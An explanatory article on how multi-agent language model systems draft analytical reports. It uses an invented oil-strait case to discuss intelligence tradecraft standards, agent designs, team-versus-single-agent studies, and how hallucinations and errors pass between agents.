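# Reliability of multi-agent language model systems that draft analytical reports

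## What an analytical report contains and what makes it reliable

An analytical report explains an event and judges its likely course for someone who has to make a decision. Its usual subjects are wars, sanctions and supply crises, where some facts are missing and the outcome is uncertain. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes the work as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. People used to do all of this work, but groups of language model agents (programs that search, read and write over many steps) now do some of it, and occasionally all of it.

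According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the CIA has produced its first report with no human involvement and plans to add assistants to all its analysis platforms to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends. Banks, commodity traders and insurers can use such systems to work out how a sanction or a blocked sea route affects the value of a cargo or a loan. Humanitarian and peacebuilding organisations can use them to judge where people will next need food or shelter, and whether a ceasefire is likely to hold.

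### The parts of a report

In an invented case, a state's coast guard begins stopping oil tankers in a strait. The energy ministry of a country that imports much of its oil through the strait asks what may happen over the next 90 days. A report that answers the ministry properly has six parts.

| Part | What it is | In the strait report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Facts, with their sources | Ship-tracking records and news stories about seven tankers that the coast guard stopped last week |
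| Key judgment | A main conclusion, on which the reader may act | The stops will probably continue, but the strait will stay open |
| Scenarios | Reasoned accounts of the different ways events could develop | The stops end after talks; they turn into routine inspections that delay every cargo; the coast guard closes the strait |
| Signposts | Observable events that would show which scenario is coming about | The coast guard publishes inspection rules; warships join the patrols |
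| Implications | What each scenario would mean for the reader's interests and choices | If delays become routine, the ministry has to draw on its stocks or buy oil that arrives by another route |
| Statement of confidence | How solid the basis for the judgments is | Low, because nobody outside the government knows what orders the coast guard has |

Some errors in these parts matter more than others. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), states that the central argument of a typical intelligence product rests on a small number of strong pieces of evidence. A key claim is a factual claim that would change a key judgment if it were false. If the ministry believes that the coast guard is singling out its cargoes, the destination of the seven tankers is a key claim. Their tonnage is not, and a mistake about it would embarrass the writer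 without misleading the ministry.

The parts also differ in how soon a reviewer can check them. The reviewer can compare the evidence with its sources on the day the report is finished, but may have to wait up to 90 days to find out whether the key judgment was right. The ministry will have acted by then.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned patterns of words from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. On its own, it could answer the ministry only from its training, which ended before the coast guard stopped the first tanker. Retrieval fills that gap by using a search tool to find documents relevant to the question and giving their text to the model before it answers. SCSP credits retrieval with improving answers and making the model less likely to infer a wrong one from statistical patterns, but the model can still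 do so.

An agent is a language model that has a task, instructions and tools such as web search, and acts in several steps. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a loop in which the agent plans, picks a tool, uses it, observes the result and repeats. The loop lets an agent follow up on what it finds, unlike a system that searches once and then answers. For example, if the first search on the strait finds a news story in which the coast guard cites a customs law, the agent can then look for the law.

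The trade name for an agent that writes reports is a "deep research" agent, and OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce it to three actions. The agent can search the web, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts; it can fetch the full text of one page; and it can stop. The pages it has fetched form a pool of evidence, D. From the question q and the pool D the model then writes the report r:

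r = f(q, D; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that hold whatever the model learned. The formula shows where much of the trouble starts, since the text of the report can come from θ as easily as from D. If the outline calls for a paragraph on earlier incidents in the strait and the agent has found nothing on them, the model may write the paragraph anyway, and it will look like the paragraphs around it. A statement that the agent's material does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true.

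A multi-agent system consists of several agents with different tasks that pass work to one another. Each transfer of text, notes or citations from one agent to the next is a hand-off. The agent that assigns the work, and usually assembles the result, is the orchestrator. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which the orchestrator splits the question into tasks, which for the strait might be the ships, the legal basis for the stops and the ministry's oil stocks. Reader agents extract information from documents, and an aggregator merges their extracts into a "mini-report" for each task. Once the orchestrator has enough information or has used up its computing budget, a writer agent composes the final text from the mini-reports and links each claim to its source. Because the writer works from other agents' summaries of the documents, a link shows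 where a claim came from but not whether the claim still matches the source.

### Directive 203 as a measure of a good report

Intelligence services wrote down standards for good reports well before language models could draft them. The best-known are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which binds the US intelligence agencies and dates from 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since been amended. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and to follow nine "tradecraft" standards for the reasoning and the text. Companies, universities and allied services also apply these standards, and experts discussed how they do so at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft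 Standards Conference* (2020).

Six of the nine apply directly to the strait report. On sourcing, analysts must identify the sources for their judgments and describe anything that affects the quality of those sources, including age, completeness, the source's access and motives, and possible deception. If two news stories about the tankers both quote the coast guard's spokesman, the report should make clear that the ministry has only one source.

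The rule on uncertainty distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which are often conflated in ordinary speech. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on how much material supports the judgment, how good that material is and how well the analyst understands the subject. A reader who confuses the two may mistake a guess for a finding. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write "The strait will likely stay open" and then, in a separate sentence, "Our confidence is low, because we have no information on the coast guard's orders."

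A report must distinguish assumptions from evidence. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it is wrong. The argument in the strait case depends almost entirely on the assumption that the coast guard is carrying out government policy. If a local commander is acting alone, a telephone call between the governments might end the matter.

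That possibility also falls under the rule on alternatives, which requires analysts to weigh differing explanations systematically. The stops could be customs enforcement, pressure on the importing country, or the commander's own initiative, and analysts would expect different events next month under each explanation. The rule matters most when an unlikely event would do great damage, as a closure of the strait would.

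Relevance means addressing what the findings imply for the reader, here a ministry that manages stocks. Logic means stating a clear main message at the start, making judgments that the evidence supports, disclosing significant information that counts against them, and avoiding contradictions.

The other three standards concern changes from earlier judgments, accuracy, and the use of maps and charts. Cautious writers tend to forget that, under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment to lower the risk of being wrong, and should express likelihood, timing and outcome precisely enough for someone to check them later. The statement "Tensions may persist" cannot be proved wrong over any 90-day period, and the ministry can do nothing with it.

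The directive's description of good work is hard to improve on, but it is weaker as a test of a machine's work, because a language model can easily produce the outward form of every standard. For example, *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes two systems, one with a single agent and one with an orchestrator and subagents, that look for the causes of failed nightly tests at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. Both fill in a report with fields for assumptions, limitations and confidence, much as ODNI would want. But the agent's stated confidence is uncalibrated, meaning that nobody has checked it against how often the agent is right. An engineer who knows this can allow for it, but a minister reading "high confidence" probably cannot.

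Scoring reports against the standards has its own problems. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asked whether ODNI's method for rating human analysts' reports is reliable and valid, and whether the standards are clear enough to apply. Language models make scoring harder. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how anyone could verify that a model complies with the directive when it may invent its sources. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that current policy does not establish how to validate a machine's judgments.

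An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, would extend the rules by having analysts document the data that went into an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a particular model. Another proposal, The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, notes that finished documents usually omit the explanations an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed, and suggests that AI tools could record them all. Such a log would be useful if someone reviewed it. Yu and colleagues warn that a correct answer can come from invalid reasoning, which readers can detect only by checking the intermediate steps.

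### Five questions about one sentence

Calling a report "reliable" can mean at least five things. Are the facts true? Do the sources support them? Does the reasoning follow? Are the probabilities calibrated? Would a second run reach the same judgments? A single sentence from the strait report can do well on one of these and badly on the next:

> The coast guard stopped seven tankers last week, all of them bound for our ports, so it will very likely go on singling out our cargoes over the next 90 days.

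Suppose ship-tracking records confirm that there were seven stops and that all seven ships were heading to the ministry's country, but the citation leads to a news story that gives only the number of stops. The sentence is true, but its citation does not fully support it. A ministry official who follows the link cannot confirm where the ships were heading, which is the part that matters.

A claim can also match its source exactly and still be false because the source is wrong. One study in the survey by Palmieri and colleagues put misinformation at 9% across 1.96 million posts in Twitter communities devoted to open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). An agent that accurately quotes and cites false posts will repeat their errors.

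Truth and support therefore need to be measured separately, but few studies have measured either. Of the 74 studies in the July 2026 survey, more than twenty mention hallucination as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system. That system, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieval, had a hallucination rate of 4%, a factual accuracy of 92% and a citation accuracy of 96%. These figures are weak evidence about systems in use today, because the test data were private, the conditions were favourable, and newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They do show that a system's factual accuracy can differ from its citation accuracy.

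The inference marked by "so" also depends on who else uses the strait, because that determines whether seven out of seven suggests a campaign against one country. If nine in ten tankers there are bound for the ministry's ports, officers who picked ships at random would get seven out of seven almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If only three in ten are, they would get it about once in 4,600 tries. The sentence leaves out that share, so its conclusion does not follow even if the facts and citations are sound, though it might still come true.

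Faults of this kind are easy to miss. Pfaff observes that machine-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Palmieri and colleagues add that accurate citations support the individual claims but not the framing, meaning which evidence the system selected and how heavily it weighted each piece. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, reports that a system built to follow geopolitical events on X in real time had weaknesses in producing analysis and in handling adversarial content.

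"Very likely" means 80 to 95% on ODNI's scale. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so it can only be assessed over many judgments. If the coast guard stops singling out the country's cargoes next week, that would not by itself show that the system is miscalibrated, since things that are 85% likely fail to happen 15% of the time. Of twenty judgments the system marks "very likely", about 16 to 19 should come true, allowing for chance. If only eleven do, the ministry should read the system's "very likely" as closer to an even chance. Checking every fact and citation in all twenty reports would not have revealed this.

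The last question rarely arises with human analysts, because nobody asks them to write the same report twice from scratch. A language model can easily be asked to do so, but identical inputs can result in different outputs, as Air University notes. Suppose a second run finds the same seven tankers and the same news story but concludes that further singling out is "roughly an even chance". One version might lead the ministry to buy oil elsewhere and the other to wait, even though nothing in the world has changed between the runs. If the second run also searched the web again, the difference may come from new pages, so a fair comparison gives both runs the same saved material. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a model that overlooks the missing traffic figure once may well overlook it every time and produce the same unfounded judgment in all ten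 of ten runs.

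## How the work is divided among agents

Splitting report writing into steps for different models predates today's agents. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that turns large volumes of news into situation reports for intelligence analysts, with the war in Ukraine as an example. The program divides the news into two-week spans and groups the news in each span into major events, each of which becomes a chapter. A small language model writes a headline for each event, and the program uses it to search for more articles. A large language model then writes strategic questions about the event, such as whether Russia is positioning forces for a further advance, and these become the section headings. For each question, a smaller model picks out the relevant claims in the articles, and a large one summarises them with links to the sources.

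While designing the program, Gangi Reddy and colleagues interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience. Nine saw AI mainly as a way to improve their own work, and eight judged its trustworthiness much as they would a colleague's. Four wanted control over everything from the choice of sources to the narrative, while six were content to review the result as they would a junior colleague's work. An expert analyst who later edited the program's summaries removed less than 2.5% of the information and spent most of the effort adding evidence to support the claims.

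SmartBook follows the same steps in the same order for every crisis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that letting agents choose their next step suits research better than a fixed sequence, because nobody can predict which steps will be necessary.

### The strait question from planner to writer

A typical system has six roles under the orchestrator, though one agent may fill several of them. The planner turns the energy ministry's question into an outline and a list of research tasks: which tankers the coast guard stopped, on what legal basis, who else uses the strait, and how long the ministry's oil stocks would last. It hands this plan to the orchestrator. An omission from the plan can carry through to the report. If the plan has no task on who else uses the strait, probably no later agent will look for that information,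 and the report's conclusion on whether the coast guard is singling out the country's cargoes will not take it into account.

A searcher receives a query and returns extracts or summaries of the pages it finds, with their URLs. It may be a small language model or a commercial search service. A researcher receives one task from the plan, sends queries to the searchers, reads the results, decides whether to search again and writes notes with citations.

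The analyst works from all the researchers' notes. For the strait, it decides which explanation of the stops fits best, then builds scenarios and assigns each a probability. It passes on draft judgments with the reasons for each. The critic receives the judgments and the notes and returns a list of faults, for example that nothing in the notes supports "singling out". The orchestrator can then send a researcher back to look for the traffic figures. Finally, the writer receives the outline, the corrected judgments and the notes, and writes the text the ministry will read.

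Everything in this chain depends on what the agents write to one another. Anthropic's lead agent (its name for the orchestrator) at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent went off to study the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. An assignment for the strait that meets those requirements might read:

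> Find the destination of each of the seven tankers that the coast guard stopped last week. Use ship-tracking records first, and news stories only to identify the ships. Return one record per ship with its destination, the source, the exact passage and any doubts. Leave the legal basis of the stops to the researcher assigned to it.

The researcher might return this record for the fourth ship:

> The destination field of the ship-tracking record, retrieved the day after the stop, lists one of our own ports. This is uncertain because the crew types the field in by hand and no port authority has confirmed the destination.

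The analyst now knows that the destination is only what the crew declared. If the researcher had returned only "All seven tankers were bound for our ports", neither the analyst nor the writer could have known that.

### AI-Q and MS-Agent

Real systems combine these roles in different ways. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed two open-source systems, AI-Q from the chipmaker NVIDIA and MS-Agent from ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. In May 2026, the two systems were the top-ranked open-source entries on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports.

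| | AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans, and when | A planner agent, with search results in front of it | The orchestrator, before the first search |
| What the researcher gets from a search | Extracts from the top three pages, and one answer that summarises them together | Extracts and a separate summary for each page |
| Form of the research notes | Text with numbered citations | Structured notes, each with an identifier and a list of sources |
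| Who writes the report | The orchestrator | A reporter agent, one chapter at a time; the orchestrator then edits |
| Models in the version tested | GPT-5.2 as planner and orchestrator; Nemotron Nano 30B as researcher | GPT-5 as orchestrator; GPT-5 mini as researcher and reporter; GPT-5 nano as searcher |

When the event is recent, it probably matters a good deal whether the planner searches before it writes the outline. After a search it can set tasks specific to the event, such as finding the customs law that the coast guard cited. Otherwise it has only the question and its training, so its outline is likely to cover straits in general. Writing one chapter at a time can also produce contradictions. The chapter on scenarios may treat a closure as remote while the chapter on implications recommends that the ministry prepare for one, and the orchestrator has to catch the conflict when it edits.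 Hirsch and colleagues list no separate critic in either system.

Both systems reserve their strongest model for the orchestrator and give most of the reading to cheaper ones. This saves money, since reading accounts for much of the text that passes through such a system, but little evidence supports the arrangement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement and its reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require information from several websites. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-5 nano in the subagents, the system answered 19% of the questions correctly. With the two models swapped, it answered 21% correctly. The same swap raised the score from 37% to 42% for a pair of Claude models and from 18% to 23% for a pair of Gemini models.

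With only 100 questions, gaps of two to five points could be chance, although all three are in the same direction. The questions also call for short answers, whereas AI-Q's orchestrator has to write a long report, where a weak model could do more damage. For GPT-5 and Gemini, using the stronger model in every role beat both mixtures by 13 to 19 points. For Claude, Kim and colleagues give two scores for the team using only the stronger model, 43% and 32%, so it is unclear how that team compares with the mixtures.

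NVIDIA has also published other versions of its design. Its sample configuration uses a Nemotron model for planning and keeps a GPT model only for the orchestrator. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says that in a release candidate, a separate writer agent does the final synthesis. It also lists a clarifier agent that asks a person to approve the plan before the deep research begins. At that point, the ministry could notice that the plan has no task on who else uses the strait, and fix it before any deep research is done on an incomplete plan. A result for "AI-Q" therefore applies to one version with one choice of models, and a buyer should ask which version and models were tested.

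### Choices in the design

Some of the strait tasks can run at the same time, because the researcher on oil stocks needs nothing from the researcher on the ships. Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each uses three or more tools at a time. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the lead agent waits for the whole group to finish and cannot steer the subagents in the meantime, and the subagents cannot coordinate with one another. For example, if the researcher on the ships discovers in the first minute that the coast guard released one tanker after checking its customs papers, the researcher on the legal basis could use that immediately but will not learn it until the next round. The scenarios have to wait because they depend on every researcher's findings.

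A second choice is whether to put one agent in charge. In AI-Q, MS-Agent and Anthropic's system, the findings pass through a central orchestrator. It can detect that two researchers disagree about the number of tankers, but it is also a bottleneck, and whatever it overlooks may be missing from the report. In the alternative, which Kim and colleagues call decentralised, equal agents read each other's answers over several rounds and try to agree. They also tested a hybrid design, in which agents under an orchestrator may also talk to each other, and an independent design, in which the agents never communicate and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A central orchestrator seems the natural choice for a report that needs one consistent line of argument, though its advantage in the tests below depends heavily on the task.

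The form of the hand-off determines which details reach the next agent. AI-Q's researcher agents write ordinary text with numbered citations, which the next agent can easily reuse, but they pass on a doubt only if they mention it in the text. An MS-Agent note has separate fields for its content, the evidence against it, a summary, and the sources, graded for quality. If two sources contradict each other, the system can also create a conflict record that describes the discrepancy and its resolution, and identifies the notes concerned. In the strait case, if one news story reported seven stops and another six, a conflict record would keep both numbers visible to the writer.

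Structured notes have weaknesses too. An MS-Agent note lists its sources once for the whole note, so a later agent cannot tell which source supports which sentence. The note's identifier must also be converted back into a web address before the report goes out. Hirsch and colleagues found that this conversion sometimes fails, leaving the reader with a citation to an internal note that means nothing outside the system.

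For some kinds of output, Anthropic instead recommends that the subagent save its full work to a file and pass only a reference to the lead agent, which avoids the losses from repeated copying and summarising. Its system adds citations after the research is finished, when a citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where they belong. A citation added this way shows that a source matches the sentence, but the writer may have taken the sentence from somewhere else.

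The last choice is what to keep from the run. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The system also saves its state regularly so that a run can resume after a failure. Neither record would help an official who wants to know where the phrase "all of them bound for our ports" came from. She needs a trace that contains every agent's input and output, in order, and the text of each page as it was when the agent read it.

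Hirsch and colleagues had to add code to AI-Q to get a trace in the form they needed. The code writes numbered files and marks each as a tool call, a tool result or a model's output, with the name of the agent. They took the source pages from this log instead of downloading them again, because pages change and some are behind paywalls. NVIDIA points developers to LangSmith, a commercial tool, for monitoring traces. Anthropic also traces its runs, but to protect its users it monitors patterns of decisions and not the contents of individual conversations, which the ministry would need.

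### Do several agents do better than one?

The main technical argument for using several agents is that each has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. One research agent can read long tracking records while another reads the customs code, and neither needs room for the other's material. A single agent has to fit everything in one window, but until that window is full, it can still consult the tracking records while it writes about the law. Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for the detail a team loses when its agents have to compress what they know into messages.

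Anthropic's comparison is the best-known evidence in favour of teams. On an internal test in 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The gains were largest on broad questions that split into independent parts. Asked to name the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran slow, sequential searches and failed.

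The team also used far more text. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat. At the same price per token, a team therefore costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, another test of finding obscure facts on the web. A single agent allowed four times as many tokens might therefore have narrowed the gap. Anthropic does not report such a comparison, and it was testing its own product.

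To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues ran one agent and the four team designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They aimed to give every design the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+81%) | independent (+57%) |
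| Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+9%) | independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+6%) | independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+2%) | centralised (−19%) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2%) | independent (−15%) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39%) | independent (−70%) |

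Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied very widely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to whether the task divides naturally. In the financial questions, one agent could follow news and regulation, a second could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, but the team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

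The gain in finance may be partly due to extra work. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the budgets, but according to their appendix, the single agent could take 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45 (three subagents with three steps each, over five rounds). In practice, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The extra turns take time even when the number of tokens is equal.

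From the same data Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb, that more agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 P

where P is the single agent's success rate, expressed in standard deviations from the average. The expression falls to zero at P ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The rule fitted 94% of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. However, the coefficient of −0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the fact that all the results come from only six sets of tasks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that survives this correction shows something weaker, namely that teams do better on the tasks that a single agent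 also does better on. The 45% line is a rough guide at most.

Results for newer models are mixed. Kim and colleagues repeated the web questions with three models that were not in the main study. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in the best of the four teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Picking the best of four designs after seeing the scores overstates the teams' advantage somewhat, but is unlikely to account for 14 points. The regression had predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it was best for none, so the regression is not yet a safe way to choose a design for a new model. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that a team adds less when the single agent is stronger. If so, the benefit of a team may be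 shrinking on questions of this kind.

Coordinating larger teams also takes more turns and tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to teams of up to four agents, and it implies about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although ten is far outside the range they measured. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports token use for teams that develop applications. Use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but the total, which the customer pays for, kept rising as the team grew. Anthropic writes limits into its lead agent's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Early versions of the system started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries.

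None of the six sets of tasks involves writing scenarios or a forecast, so their results apply to the strait report only by analogy. Collecting facts about ships, law and oil stocks resembles the financial questions, and several researchers will probably do it better and faster than one. Explaining the stops, building scenarios from that explanation and drawing implications from them are more like the planning tasks, because each step depends on the one before. On this evidence, the ministry should divide the collection among a few researchers and give the analysis to one agent that can open all of their notes. It should also test a single agent on a handful of past questions with the same token budget as the team, because the team is worth using only if it does better than that agent.

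## How errors arise and pass from agent to agent

Dividing the strait question among several agents adds hand-offs, and at each hand-off an agent can drop or change a claim. The destination of a tanker may pass from the searcher to the researcher, and then to the analyst, the critic, the writer and the orchestrator, which makes five hand-offs. If each one preserves a claim with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance that the claim arrives intact is

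0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

About 86 of 100 claims would then reach the ministry as the searcher found them. If a key judgment rests on four claims, all four would arrive intact about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

### Where the independence assumption fails

Some claims are more likely to be lost in a hand-off than others, which the calculation ignores. Suppose that 90 of the 100 claims are plain facts that always survive, while ten carry a caveat, such as "the crew types the destination in by hand", which each hand-off preserves with probability 0.7. On average, 97% of the claims still survive the first hand-off intact. After five hand-offs, about 92 claims are intact, compared with 86 in the earlier calculation, but fewer than two of the ten caveats are left (10 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.7). The ministry would probably rather lose a few plain facts than most of the caveats.

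Measured losses slow down in this way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make 20 edits in a row to documents from 52 professional fields. The edits came in pairs, with the second reversing the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged the files again. A perfect model would restore the original document, so any difference at the end is damage.

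Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 94.2% of the content after the first pair of edits. At that rate, 55% would remain after ten pairs, but 73.1% did. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%, compared with the 56% predicted by a constant rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9%, compared with a predicted 72%. Losses slowed, probably because the fragile content goes first. One early measurement is also a poor guide to later losses, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after one pair (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. In this experiment a single model edited the documents, so the losses do not include any misunderstanding between agents.

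Agents also react to the errors they receive. An agent may adopt an error, revise it or reject it, and the layout of the system determines who sees the result. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimate these reactions by running the same question twice, once with a planted error, and scoring how far each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. For an agent v, the model is

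x_in = A_v f_v

x_out = M_v x_in

Here f_v lists the differences in everything that reaches the agent, A_v describes how they combine in its input, and M_v describes how strongly the agent passes on each kind of error. Small values in M_v mean the agent dampens errors, and large values mean it amplifies them. Linking these estimates along the workflow predicts how much a planted error will change the final answer. Across three Qwen models and six workflows, the predicted ranking of the test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that leaves out the individual agents. The questions had short answers, so it is unknown whether the method would work for a long report.

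*Hallucination Cascade* (2026), one of several recent attempts to measure how errors amplify between agents, expresses amplification as a factor for the whole chain. Errors shrink along the chain if the factor is below one and grow if it is above one. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where some agents were assigned as reviewers. This was a harsh test, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions, and a mistake in a research agent's notes carries less authority.

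The chance of catching an error also depends on where it is in the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that in a pipeline for numerical financial work, the probability that an error would escape all later checks rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between agents to 89.3% at the last. This is probably because a wrong number is easier to spot next to its source than after it has become a trend or a recommendation. The percentages apply only to that pipeline, but the ministry's system should still check the tankers' destinations in the researcher's record rather than wait for the finished scenario.

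Finally, claims in the same report often share a source. If a researcher confuses two ports with similar names, the error can affect the key judgment, the scenarios and the implications at once, and the three passages will seem to confirm one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that interaction between agents can make known failures more or less frequent and can create new ones. The figure of 86 in 100 is therefore useful only as a warning about long chains. A record of the run is needed to find out how a particular system affects the accuracy of its claims.

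### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues used such records to find which agent introduced each error. They tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and a third open-source system, TrajectoryKit, which runs all its agents on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model from OpenAI. They compared what each agent wrote with what it received, treating that input as correct. An agent that accurately repeats a false note therefore passes, while the agent that wrote the note fails. The usual test of a research report, which compares its sentences with the sources they cite, can show that a sentence lacks support but not which agent is responsible.

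A model judge (a language model used to score text, here GPT-5 mini) assesses one sentence at a time. It copies every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence, and the program verifies that those passages appear in the input. The judge then answers four questions in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Error if the answer is no | Example from the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input support the whole sentence? | Hallucination | The writer adds that the tankers were carrying crude oil, which no note mentions |
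| Does it still do so without the passages that have no citation? | Uncited input reliance | The writer repeats the planner's remark, made without a source, that the coast guard has done this before |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output | The writer takes the number of tankers from a cited note and drops the citation |
| Do its citations cover everything in it? | Insufficient citations | The sentence gives the number of tankers and their destinations, but cites only the story with the number |

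Extracts copied word for word from a page have a simpler test, which is whether the whole page supports them. An exact extract can still mislead by leaving out context. For example, it might read "The coast guard will close the strait" when the next sentence on the page attributes that claim to an opposition politician.

Hirsch and colleagues trace the errors that reach the reader, starting with sentences in the final report that their cited sources do not support. For each sentence, they first test the agent that wrote it. If that agent fails, they attribute the error to it and stop. If it passes, they test the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and continue backward until an agent fails or they reach an original web page.

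In one of these trails, AI-Q's search service summarised several pages and added a claim that was in none of them, that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to the articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note correctly, so the report contained an unsupported claim with links to three real articles. In another case, the researcher invented a set of scheduling commands for Google's cloud software, and the orchestrator reduced them to a general statement that such scheduling was possible. The vaguer version is harder to recognise as an invention because it contains no command that a reader could try.

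The method depends on the model judge, so Hirsch and colleagues compared it with people. Two graduate students from a group of four labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreement. Before that, the students' agreement was κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge chose the same label as the students' final verdict for 76% of the sentences (κ = 0.62), and the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Because the judge and the students disagreed on about one label in four, differences of a few points between agents mean little. The students' instructions describe sentences from final reports, so people do not appear to have separately checked the judge's verdicts on the researchers' notes.

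### Faulty notes and faulty reports

Hirsch and colleagues based their main results on a sample of up to ten sentences from each agent for each of 20 DeepResearch Bench questions. The upper part of the table shows how much of each agent's sampled output was faulty, as a share.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of a single page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
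| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Final report** | | | |
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Share of errors that began at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

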